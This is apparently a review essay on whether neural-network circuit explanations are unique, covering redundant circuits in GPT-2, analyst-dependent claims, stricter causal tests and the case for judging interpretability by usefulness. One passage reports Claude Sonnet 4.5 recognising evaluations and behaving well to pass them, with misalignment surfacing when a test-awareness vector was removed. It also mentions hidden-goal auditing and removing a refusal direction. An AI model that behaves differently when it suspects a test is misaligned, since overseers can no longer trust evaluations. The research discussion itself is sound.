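|E| is the number of connections in the network, and σ(l_e) is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how strongly the search favours keeping connection e. The search minimizes a weighted sum of this penalty and three others, which discourage poor performance, large circuits, and circuits whose removal leaves the task intact.

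On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, this produced two circuits.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the network without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that appear in at least one of them. The model counts as correct if it ranks the right name above the wrong one, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

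Two things may explain why the network fails without A even though B can do the task perfectly. First, removing A also removes the 96 connections it shares with B, and B may not work without them. Second, when Chen and colleagues tested B alone, they set about 31,000 other connections to zero. Most of these are active when only A is missing, and some may favour the wrong name. Near-chance accuracy without A therefore shows that the rest of the network fails as a whole, but it does not rule out a second circuit.

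The shared connections probably matter a great deal. Chen and colleagues ran 20 such searches and found 11 connections that appeared in all 20 circuits. That is far more overlap than chance would produce, since even four random circuits of that size would usually have no connection in common. Chen and colleagues call the overlap negligible because 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit. But the 11 shared connections alone were over 90% accurate, and three of them alone were 86.7% accurate. The results therefore fit one small core with interchangeable extras at least as well as they fit 20 separate mechanisms.

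Chen and colleagues reply that even the core is unnecessary. When they banned the three connections, the search found no circuit with over 80% accuracy on the full task, but it did find good circuits when all the prompts had the names in the same order. These circuits are weaker evidence than they seem because they may have solved an easier problem. If the right name always comes first, a circuit can succeed by always outputting the first name, without detecting which name is repeated.

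With zero ablation, the three-connection circuit may also get the right answer in a way that the full model does not. The connections run from the input through the first layer of neurons to one attention head, and from there to the output. None of them feeds the signals that determine where the head attends, so it attends equally to all the earlier words. It can still favour the right name if it lowers the score of each name it attends to, because the wrong name appears twice. This appears to be a head that Wang and colleagues found lowering the right name's score in ordinary runs. Chen and colleagues say that their circuits are active in normal operation, but an experiment that zeroes about 96% of the connections cannot establish that.

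Their results with another search method show that the size of a class depends on what counts as equivalent. When the circuits only had to choose the right name, 35 of the 644 connections that appeared in any run appeared in every run. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for all possible next words, 226 of 787 did. Many of the alternatives are equivalent only when the comparison is limited to the two names.

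Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. If each connection adds a fixed amount to the output, a large network has so many subsets of connections that some very different ones should add up to nearly the same total. But their theorem assumes that a pair of matching subsets with little overlap exists, and that effects add up almost linearly even after heavy pruning. It explains how several circuits could arise but doesn't show that they are separate mechanisms.

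### Circuits from rare and common words

Makou and colleagues found evidence for a single mechanism by testing what circuits do instead of how much they overlap. Five Pythia models had to copy from a sequence of random words, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the right answer is D. The researchers kept this task fixed but varied how common the words were in the models' training data. They extracted 75 circuits, with three repeats per model for each of four word-frequency bands and a mixed control.

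In the largest model, most of the difference between circuits from different bands came from searching again on a new sample of words. These circuits looked specialized because their average overlap was only 37%, but repeats within one band averaged just 38%.

To test for specialization directly, Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared under all five conditions and added those found under only one. If the added connections specialized in rare words, they should have helped mostly with rare words. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 75.6 points on the band where they were found and by 73.3 on the others. Across the five models, other bands gained 81% to 97% as much as the original band. In the four larger models, Makou and colleagues also copied internal values from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. The output followed the copied values at least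 94% of the time, whether or not the bands matched.

To check that the pipeline could detect separate mechanisms, they trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorized answer after another. In six models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule transferred almost perfectly, while the components specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The pipeline can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models designed to have them.

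Calling the circuits "interchangeable" is still a little too strong. In the largest model, circuits from rare words scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits from common words scored only 71.7% on rare ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Even if that is correct, the circuits are not equivalent for a user who cares about rare words, because an equivalence should hold in both directions.

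The same experiments show that requiring a connection to appear in every circuit can hide what the circuits share. In the largest model, the connections found under all five conditions kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding those found under at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap. The searches seem to select among connections that can substitute for one another, so few connections appear every time, even when most circuits contain a working version of the same mechanism.

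This supports two explanations for the variety: the search is unstable, and several small circuits can substitute for one another. Makou and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the model contains several independent pathways. Showing this would require ablating several circuits together and separately to see whether one keeps working when the others are gone.

### When analysts' choices change the claim

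*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often different analysts would report the same explanation. The study was motivated by the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic. A circuit is poor evidence for such a document if a second competent analyst would have reported a different explanation.

Mahale listed published options for seven choices, including the search method, ablation, metric and size threshold. This gave 15,840 usable combinations, or specifications, for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. For 8,279 of them, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each gave a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a claim, such as "early layers, distributed", based on the circuit's size and where most of it lay.

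If n_c specifications lead to claim c and N lead to any claim, the probability that two of them disagree is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

F was 73.2%. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", accounted for 41.1% of the specifications, and "late layers, sparse" for 28.5%.

These two claims could describe a large circuit and a small one inside it, although Mahale regards them as contradictory. Comparing only circuits of the same size, and dropping size from the claim, gives a more convincing figure, with claims differing in 27.1% of pairs. This average includes the largest circuits, with 5,000 or 10,000 connections, which all led to the same claim. Among circuits of up to 2,000 connections, the rate was between 34% and 58%.

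Mahale proposes that a provider may file a claim only if at least a fraction 1 − α of the specifications agree on it, where α is a tolerance set in advance. A tolerance of 20% requires at least 80% agreement. The provider must also publish the list of specifications and the program that writes the claims. Regulators then don't have to decide which specification is correct. Vaguer wording makes agreement easier, but none of the wordings Mahale tried would pass.

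| What the claim states | Different claims | Pairs that disagree | Share of the most common claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers, size and part of the prompt | 12 | 76.8% | 41.1% |
| Layers and size | 9 | 73.2% | 41.1% |
| Layers only | 3 | 57.3% | 47.9% |
| Part of the prompt only | 2 | 39.5% | 72.9% |

Much of the gain from coarser wording comes from having fewer possible claims. With only two, disagreement can hardly exceed 50%, so 39.5% is about 79% of the maximum. With nine, 73.2% is about 82% of the maximum. A provider could also pass at any tolerance by writing "some part of the network does this". The rule must therefore also require the claim to exclude something a reader might have believed.

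The share of pairs that disagree also depends on which specifications are on the list. One metric was used in 52% of the surviving specifications because circuits rarely failed it. Analysts tend to use a few popular settings, so two analysts might agree more often than two specifications picked at random from the list. Fixing the metric would reduce disagreement more than fixing any other choice, but 59.4% of pairs would still disagree.

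### Agreement prompt by prompt

Mahale considered the possibility that these circuits are interchangeable, as Makou and colleagues' results suggest, and rejected it. If they were, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Two circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts, counting a prompt when both were right or both were wrong. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.015:

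κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the circuits' errors were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Makou and colleagues report higher agreement, 78% to 93% in their four larger models, but this is roughly what chance would produce and adds little to the transfer tests. Their circuits were also far more accurate, averaging between 88% and 96%. Two circuits that are each right 88% of the time, with unrelated errors, agree on 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of prompts. At 96%, they agree on 92%. Kappa was near zero for circuits from the same band and between 0.15 and 0.27 for circuits from different bands. It is odd that circuits from the same band agreed less, but those pairs may not have been scored on the same prompts, because each repeat used newly generated ones.

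Weak circuits explain part of Mahale's result. Average accuracy rose with circuit size from 51% to 95%, and a third of the circuits had only ten connections. On a choice between two names, 51% accuracy is about chance, and two circuits at that level will have a kappa near zero. Their disagreement is not evidence about whether circuits that can do the task are interchangeable.

Kappa has a different problem at high accuracy, where it depends almost entirely on whether a few errors coincide. If two circuits are each wrong on 5 of 100 prompts and share one error, they agree on 92 prompts and kappa is 0.16. If they share none, they agree on 90 and kappa is −0.05. If one circuit is always right and the other is right 99% of the time, kappa is exactly 0. Chen and colleagues' two perfect circuits agree on every prompt, but their kappa is undefined (0/0).

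Neither problem fully accounts for the circuits in between. Two circuits that are each right 75% of the time make plenty of errors, and if they shared a mechanism, we would expect them to fail on many of the same prompts. Mahale found a kappa of at most 0.047 at every size, which is evidence that many of these partly working circuits are not interchangeable. The two studies also varied different things. Makou and colleagues mostly kept one search method and one ablation while changing the words, whereas Mahale changed the method, ablation and metric together. Circuits may well be interchangeable when researchers fix the method but not when they change it.

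A fairer comparison would run the transfer and value-swapping tests only on those of Mahale's circuits that preserve most of the model's accuracy. Mahale's results also cover only one model and one task. A replication on Pythia-160M was planned but had not been run when the paper appeared in August 2026.

### Reporting a class that nobody can list

Exhaustive search is feasible only in tiny networks, so a critic could fairly ask what it means to report a class of circuits in a language model.

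Researchers can report a sample and say how they searched for it. Such a report should give:

- the search method, the number of runs, and what changed between them;
- the standard that a circuit had to meet, and how many runs met it;
- how much the accepted circuits overlap, and which parts most of them share;
- whether each circuit works on the others' prompts;
- the purpose for which the authors treat them as equivalent.

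The invented team studying "is" and "are" might write: "We ran 20 searches with a penalty for reusing heads. Seventeen found a circuit of at most 20 heads that keeps at least 80% of the right verb's lead under mean ablation. All 17 circuits share six heads, and each meets the 80% standard on the others' sentences. We treat them as equivalent for predicting the model's answers on short sentences, but not for removing the behaviour."

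The number of runs limits what the sample can show. If 20 independent runs all find the same kind of circuit, the team can be 95% confident that this search method finds another kind less than about 14% of the time, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. This doesn't limit how many other kinds the model contains, because a method can return the same kind every time even when many others exist. It therefore helps to include runs with an overlap penalty, which are better at exposing alternatives but don't show how common they are.

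Compute also limits how many circuits a team can find. Makou and colleagues needed about 736 hours of GPU time for their 75 circuits, or roughly ten hours per circuit, including the time spent choosing thresholds. They recommend at least three runs, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. A team that has compute for only a few runs can still report a class, but it should say that the class contains the circuits it found and may contain many others.

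## Arguments for seeking one explanation or judging by usefulness

The proposals so far, including reporting a class of explanations, assume that rival explanations will remain and that authors should word their claims accordingly. Some researchers would rather eliminate the rivals. When incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well, they see this as a sign that the tests are not strict enough, and would improve the tests before weakening the claims. Others think rivals hardly matter, because an explanation that lets people predict and control a model is good enough.

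### The case for stricter tests

On any given input, a network carries out one series of calculations. If two accounts of those calculations conflict, at least one is wrong, and a test that both pass has failed to detect the error. Researchers should therefore look for evidence that rules one out instead of reporting both.

Direct evidence also shows that common tests are too easy to pass. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis that did not correct for the number of comparisons, they found brain regions that seemed to respond. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that several interpretability methods, including some causal ones, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.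 They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and report its uncertainty. They call this approach pragmatic but still consider identifiability critical to understanding why the field is prone to false discoveries.

Researchers could tighten the tests by demanding more of causal abstraction, in which they make matching changes in an algorithm and a network and compare the results. The XOR mappings passed such a test, but each had to cover only the neurons that carried the algorithm's intermediate results. A stricter version would require the explanation to account for every component and to predict the effect of overwriting any of them. In the OR network, this would rule out {A} and {B} and leave only the pair.

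Even this would not settle every disagreement. Suppose a neuron's activation is high exactly when both of its inputs are high. If high means 1, the neuron computes AND. If high means 0, it outputs 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. Both descriptions predict the same activation under every intervention. A defender of stricter tests can reasonably reply that these are one explanation in two notations. A more serious problem is that an account of every component in a language model might be no easier to understand than the model itself.

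Researchers can also combine several kinds of evidence. The inner interpretability framework of Vilas and colleagues (2024), which Méloux and colleagues discuss, requires an explanation to pass multiple complementary criteria. If three tests each independently let through 20% of wrong candidates, only 0.8% would pass all three, so of 85 wrong circuits, fewer than one would survive on average. But tests that measure nearly the same thing let through nearly the same candidates, so adding a third may not eliminate any more.

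### Which Circuit is it?

A series of posts called "Which Circuit is it?" applied increasingly demanding tests to the candidate circuits of one small network. *How Far Can Observation Take Us* reports the first experiments. The network had two hidden layers of two neurons each and learned XOR from slightly noisy inputs. The researchers listed all the subcircuits and grouped them by the neurons they kept. Each group contained several edge variants, which had the same neurons but different connections between them. The researchers first compared only the most complete variant from each group, and soon narrowed the candidates to two sets of neurons, #34 and #44.

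| Test | Effect on the candidates |
|---|---|
| Right answer on the four possible inputs | Eliminated many circuits, but several sets of neurons were perfect |
| Same answer as the network on noisy inputs | All circuits sometimes disagreed with the network, and #34 and #44 stayed close |
| Inputs far outside training, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1) | Did not separate #34 from #44 |
| Overwriting neurons inside the circuit with ordinary values | #34 followed the network's changes slightly better |
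| Overwriting neurons inside the circuit with extreme values | Most circuits passed |
| Overwriting neurons outside the circuit with ordinary values | #34 and #44 both passed |
| Overwriting neurons outside the circuit with extreme values | Every circuit failed |
| Swapping the circuit, or everything outside it, between two runs | #34 came first on two of four scores |
| The same swaps on the edge variants of #34 | All variants tied |

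The interventions, described in *Poking and Editing the Circuits*, gave #34 only a narrow lead. Setting neurons to extreme values did not help distinguish the candidates. Inside the circuit, these values probably pushed the neurons to the flat part of their response curve, where all the candidates behave alike. Outside the circuit, the excluded neurons could affect the answer when set to extreme values, but this counted equally against both candidates. It is also weak evidence about normal operation, since the excluded neurons would not ordinarily take such values.

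*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* describes the more decisive test. The researchers treated the circuit as one component and the rest of the network as its environment, then swapped values between a clean run and a corrupted one. They calculated four scores. Sufficiency and necessity came from restoring and corrupting the circuit as a whole, while completeness and independence came from doing the same to the environment:

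- **Completeness:** whether the clean environment fails to restore the output in a corrupted run.
- **Independence:** whether the output survives a corrupted environment in a clean run.

Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. Only #34 had the highest score for completeness, and it also had the highest for independence. The evidence that separated the candidates therefore came from testing what each circuit left out. (Completeness here comes from one swap of the whole environment, so it is a much weaker requirement than Wang and colleagues' condition on every subset.)

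The edge variants of #34 still tied on all four scores, although some contained connections that others lacked. This is expected because the tests overwrite the values of neurons, and the variants have the same neurons. A test that interferes with one connection at a time, such as path patching, might distinguish the variants. The post instead proposes examining the network's parameters next, meaning the strengths of its connections.

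This is the best demonstration so far that stricter tests can reduce the number of candidates, but it does not narrow them to one. A circuit can rank first without being the only one that passes. Completeness and independence also tend to favour larger circuits, because a circuit that includes the entire network leaves no environment to test. Adding criteria can also create conflicts. In a network trained without noise, circuit #44 was more robust to noisy inputs than #47, but #47 did better on inputs far outside training, so choosing between them requires deciding which criterion matters more.

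*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes a further weakness of counterfactual tests, which is that they don't properly capture cases where several causes are each sufficient for the same effect. In the OR network, for example, A and B both look irrelevant when researchers test them one at a time. Swapping the whole environment avoids this mistake, since B would restore the output and reveal that {A} is incomplete. But a test that treats the circuit as a single unit can't show what each part of it does.

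### Training networks that have fewer explanations

Researchers could also try to change the networks. Srinivas, in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, argues that training constrains a model's outputs and leaves its internals largely arbitrary. For example, the functions f(x) = 0 and g(x) = sin(πx) agree at every whole number, but their slopes there are 0 and ±π. Explaining the two functions by their slopes would give very different accounts of identical outputs. Srinivas proposes adding constraints during training, such as a preference for smooth functions, to make the internals less arbitrary.

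Srinivas addresses a slightly different problem, in which different models behave alike. The XOR experiments found many explanations of a single model with fixed weights, and making training more predictable might not solve that problem.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* examines the second problem in small networks trained on Boolean tasks, varying the architecture and training to see when several equivalent circuits appeared. Methods that encourage sparsity, such as L1 regularisation (a penalty that pushes many values towards zero), correlated only weakly with uniqueness. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Task complexity strongly predicted non-uniqueness, and simplifying the task reduced the networks to one causal pathway.

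The circuits also became more redundant as the task got simpler, which complicates that last result. A network can apparently have a single causal pathway and still contain many circuits that pass the tests, perhaps because they differ only in parts the pathway doesn't need. Whether the explanation is unique then depends on whether we count pathways or circuits. The findings are also discouraging for anyone seeking a single explanation of a language model's behavior, since language models are far wider than these networks and perform far more complex tasks. Training a network on more tasks did not make explanations unique in Méloux and colleagues' experiments either.

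### Why the sparsest circuit is not always the right one

When several circuits pass, choosing the one with the fewest parts often leaves a tie. *How Far Can Observation Take Us* shows two perfect circuits with the same neurons and the same number of connections, but in different places. When the neurons differ, it may be unclear which circuit is simpler, since one can have fewer neurons and the other fewer connections.

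Choosing the smallest circuit can also lead to a wrong explanation. In the OR network, {A} and {B} tie for the smallest, and neither is complete. Ordinary training rewards correct outputs, so there is little reason to expect a network to use the smallest set of components that could produce them. Training a model to be sparse may produce smaller circuits, but other circuits can still fit the evidence equally well.

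Joshi and colleagues make the same point about sparse autoencoders, whose training minimises

E[‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖²] + λ‖φ(a)‖₁.

Here a is the model's activations, φ turns them into features, ψ rebuilds the activations from those features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for using many features. With the first term alone, one could mix the features in any reversible way, have ψ undo the mixing, and get exactly the same error. The penalty makes some mixtures score worse, but different sets of sparse features can still score about equally well.

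More varied data can identify what a feature represents when sparsity can't. If sentiment and topic always change together in the texts, the data can't show which one a feature represents. Texts in which they change separately make it possible to tell. Joshi and colleagues cite a proof that, with enough variation of this kind, the features are unique except for their order and scale.

### The case for judging by usefulness

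Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that one could stop requiring a unique explanation and ask only that explanations predict a model's behaviour or help people manipulate it. Wu and colleagues applied a similar standard when they replied to Makelov and colleagues, dismissing a direction because patching it rarely changed the model's answer. But their reply was about one method and does not defend judging explanations by usefulness in general.

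Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives the fullest defence of judging by usefulness in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team has given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It now starts from a safety goal for future AI systems and chooses a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that should indicate progress towards that goal. For example, the goal might be to stop models from behaving differently when they recognise a test, and the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in one current model.

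Anthropic faced that problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a vector associated with this recognition. When they subtracted the vector from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of about 8%. Nanda and colleagues emphasise that the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. If they had waited for a unique circuit, the company might have released the model based on a misleading test result.

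Judging by usefulness can also be the stricter standard, because an explanation can pass every internal test and still fail when someone tries to use it. Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring how accurately and sparsely the features rebuilt a model's activations. These scores improved, but the team couldn't tell what a given error meant for anyone who wanted to use the features. They learned more when they tested a prediction that classifiers built on sparse features would work better on unfamiliar data, and found that these classifiers generally didn't.

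A proxy task can take understanding into account. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it. Researchers can also derive a task from the mechanistic claim itself. If a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests, which researchers can check.

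Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives priority to work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss signs of trouble. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have misbehaved in ways that need investigation.

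A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that researchers can rarely predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have justified their work by how useful they expected it to be within ten years. This is a good reason for some researchers to keep pursuing complete explanations, and Nanda and colleagues do not say that all such work should stop. But the objection doesn't show that any particular explanation is correct, so it has little bearing on how to report one.

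### Whether success on a proxy carries over

Joshi and colleagues answer that pragmatists need to exclude rival explanations too. People care about a proxy task because they expect success on it to carry over to the real goal. That expectation is justified only if they can rule out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal.

In terms of probability, suppose explanation E₁ implies that a method will work on future models, and E₂ implies that it won't. After the method succeeds on a proxy task,

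odds of E₁ against E₂ = prior odds × P(success | E₁) / P(success | E₂).

If success was 90% likely under both explanations, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result doesn't favour either one, however impressive it looks. If success was 90% likely under E₁ but only 30% likely under E₂, the ratio is 3, and even odds become 3 to 1 in favour of E₁.

The Sonnet 4.5 case is open to this challenge. Subtracting the vector may have revealed how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Or the subtraction may have changed its behaviour in some other way, so that some of the 8% was a side effect. Both explanations predict that misalignment will rise, but they imply different behaviour in ordinary use. Nanda and colleagues describe ruling out side effects as a core part of the problem. Their leading example of usefulness therefore depends on eliminating at least one rival explanation.

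Both sides also cite the disappointing classifiers built on sparse features. Nanda and colleagues see them as showing the value of practical tests, which exposed a weakness that did not show up in the internal scores. Joshi and colleagues see a failure of identification, because the training data did not determine which features would generalise. These readings are compatible, since the theory of identification offers a possible reason for the weakness that the tests exposed and suggests what data to add.

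Joshi and colleagues accept that methods can work without a guarantee of uniqueness. They mention that concepts extracted from a chess program helped grandmasters improve, and that some vectors reliably make models refuse. But edits to a model's knowledge can fail when someone rephrases the question, and steering vectors can behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs. They think success without a guarantee may be enough for exploration, but people deploying a system where mistakes are dangerous need to know when a method will stop working.

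A pragmatist has two good replies. First, only some rival explanations matter. If two circuits make the same predictions about everything a monitor will encounter, choosing between them would not improve the monitor. Joshi and colleagues seem to accept this when they propose matching the equivalence class to the task. Second, a guarantee depends on assumptions that someone still has to test on the model in question. Testing a method on varied inputs may take fewer resources, and it can reveal failures that the theory did not predict. Nanda and colleagues recommend doing this regularly. Their example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions. It could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

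These replies are strongest when researchers can test a method under conditions close to those of actual use. They are weaker for future models, which nobody can test yet, and for models that behave differently when they recognise a test. In those cases, much of the evidence that a method will keep working comes from understanding why it works.

The need to rule out rival explanations also varies within the pragmatic agenda. A monitor can use any internal signal that reliably accompanies misbehaviour, even one that plays no part in causing it. But finding the root cause of an incident, which Lindsey lists among the Anthropic team's current aims, requires ruling out rival explanations. If the cause could be either the training data or the wording of the prompt, investigators have to find out which it is, because the two need different remedies.

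### Whether understanding requires uniqueness

Méloux and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people prefer a single coherent explanation and feel that a question is unresolved when several conflict. This helps explain why researchers want a unique explanation, but feeling that you understand something is not evidence that you do. The better argument for uniqueness is that someone who holds two conflicting explanations doesn't know which steps the network takes where they conflict. She may still understand a good deal, including everything the two explanations agree on. Uniqueness therefore seems necessary for a complete understanding at a given level of detail, but not for a useful one.

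Explanatory pluralism is the view in the philosophy of science that one phenomenon can have several good explanations. Méloux and colleagues describe it as covering explanations that serve different goals or simplify in different ways. The competing explanations in their experiments did neither, so pluralism offers less support for accepting them all than it might seem to.

Philosophers call the more general problem underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence can fit more than one theory. Joshi and colleagues raise it by citing W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, who wrote about interpreting a speaker of an unfamiliar language. A word that seems to mean "cold" could refer to the temperature, to discomfort or to something metaphorical. Joshi and colleagues see this as a reason to claim only an equivalence class. In their view, identifiability concerns what one can reliably recover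 from the evidence rather than which things really exist.

Researchers can interact with a network far more freely than with a speaker. In principle, they should therefore be able to break many ties between explanations that would be permanent in the study of language, which gives advocates of stricter tests some encouragement. This is hard in language models because the number of possible interventions is enormous, and researchers still have to decide which ones are relevant to how the model normally works.

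The two camps have some common ground on the word "mechanism". Joshi and colleagues note that a mechanistic explanation originally meant an account of how causes produce their effects, so usefulness alone doesn't make an explanation mechanistic. Nanda and colleagues say that their broader approach is not really mechanistic interpretability, and that the label is unimportant. A steering vector can be valuable without being a mechanism, and a useful explanation is mechanistic only if it also describes steps that the network actually takes.

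Neither view gives authors a reason to write "the mechanism" before they have excluded the alternatives. Researchers who want a single explanation can report which candidates their tests eliminated and which still fit the evidence equally well. Those who judge explanations by usefulness can report what their method predicted or changed, and on which models and inputs they checked it.

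## How individual circuit papers have worded their conclusions

Most of the rules discussed so far are newer than the papers that made circuits well known, so it would be unfair to judge those papers by them. One can still ask what each paper claimed, which tests supported the claim, and whether someone reading only the abstract would have known of the gaps. The five cases below date from 2022 to 2025, and later work has added to, disputed or restated each finding.

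### Indirect objects in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues were careful to use the indefinite article in their title ("a circuit") and abstract ("an explanation"). In the body they often write "the circuit", but usually to mean the one they have just described.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also qualifies its claims early. The abstract mentions "remaining gaps in our understanding", and the introduction says that the circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests". The results section reports that when the greedy search removed its worst set of heads from both the circuit and the model, their scores differed by 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score of 3.56. By coincidence, the circuit on its own also keeps 87% of the model's score, which is the figure people usually quote.

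Wang and colleagues also compared their full circuit of 26 heads with a simpler one that left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the right name's score. The simpler circuit was more faithful, coming within 0.1 of the model's score, while the full circuit came within 0.46. They preferred the full circuit because removing random sets or whole classes of heads quickly showed that the simpler one was incomplete. But the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both, so the case for the full circuit depends on the two milder tests.

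Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking for anything they had missed. They ablated all the heads that copy the right name to the output, and the score fell by only 5%. They then selected the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the ablation. Only four of these closely resembled the heads they replaced, and two tended to copy the wrong name. They hypothesize that the backups arose because training randomly switched off parts of the network.

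Wang and colleagues put some caveats where readers need them. Right after describing the heads that detect repeated names, they list checks on those heads that they skipped for lack of time. The role of the MLP layers is easier to miss. All the main experiments left these layers intact, and the model could not do the task when the researchers ablated every MLP layer after the first. The 87% figure therefore describes 26 heads plus all the MLP layers. They state this in the body and count the MLPs among the parts they do not understand, but they open the discussion less carefully, saying that they "isolated, understood and validated" a set of heads.

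The main text reports tests of sufficiency and completeness, and shows that each head matters in some damaged version of the circuit. It reports no experiment that ablates all 26 heads together and leaves the rest of the model intact, which would test necessity directly.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to make a prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. When both names were repeated, the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. With control sentences that mentioned the wrong name a third time, the figure was 0.4%. This supports the proposed algorithm but not the claim that these heads carry it out, because any circuit that relied on repetition would make the same mistake. The researchers concede that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit.

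The title and abstract are compatible with later findings that other circuits exist for the task and that scores depend on the ablation used. Other people's summaries have sometimes dropped the hedges. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes the result as the discovery of "specific attention heads" responsible for the right answer, and does not mention the backups or the failed test. It also gives the model's accuracy as about 80%, while Wang and colleagues found that the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The two papers probably used different prompts or scoring, so "the task" also needs a definition.

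*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 refers to "the IOI circuit" and its "canonical heads". The answer also credits the work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley. One answer is weak evidence about how people describe the circuit. But people can easily leave out a phrase like "remaining gaps", and they might have kept the caveat longer if the abstract had given the figure of 3.09.

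### The Clock and the Pizza

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes a much stronger claim in its abstract: "We fully reverse engineer the algorithm learned by these networks". The networks are small transformers that learned addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The paper uses them to study grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later suddenly starts to get new ones right.

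The algorithm treats numbers as positions on a circle:

1. The network represents a and b by the sines and cosines of w·a and w·b, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k.
2. It combines them using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.
4. It adds up these scores for several values of k, so that only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

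The main network used five values of k, which the researchers call key frequencies. They tested both sufficiency and necessity. Keeping only the key frequencies in the outputs lowered the network's loss by 70%, and removing any one of the five raised it significantly. They also found ten directions in the MLP layer that carried the sines and cosines of the sum. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, and removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than random guessing (about 4.73).

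"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" claims to "fully reverse engineer the algorithm learned by these networks", which are small transformers trained on modular addition. Few circuit papers have evidence this complete, but "fully" is slightly too strong. The account fitted 433 of the 512 neurons well and explained 95% of the variation in the outputs. The phrase "these networks" also doesn't make clear that the detailed analysis covers only one network, with broadly consistent results for others reported in an appendix.

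In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the first algorithm the Clock and report finding a second, the Pizza, in which the network averages the positions of a and b instead of multiplying their coordinates. On a 12-hour clock, 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 12 and 1 all add up to 1, and the midpoints of the three pairs lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can compute the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint.

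This method has a characteristic weakness. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the pairs have different sums. The further apart two numbers are on the circle, the weaker the signal. The two algorithms therefore give different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention was fixed, both trained on addition modulo 59.

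| Measurement | Ordinary attention | Fixed attention |
|---|---|---|
| How similarly the output responds to small changes in a and in b (1 = identically) | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| How little the right answer's score depends on a − b (1 = not at all) | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy using only the three main circles | 100% | 91.4% |

All three results suggest that the first network uses the Clock and the second uses the Pizza. When the researchers isolated single circles in the second network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its outputs and the Clock formula about 75%.

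Some of the original study's tests could not distinguish the two algorithms. The extra factor in the Pizza formula averages 2/π, or about 0.64. Keeping only the parts of an ideal Pizza network's output that depend on a + b at the key frequencies leaves 0.64·cos(w(a + b − c)), which still peaks at the right answer, so the network would pass the sufficiency test on the outputs. The 95% figure is better evidence, because the Clock formula can explain only about 81% (8/π²) of the variation in an ideal Pizza network's outputs. The Clock therefore still looks right for the original study's main network, and Zhong and colleagues accept it for networks of that type.

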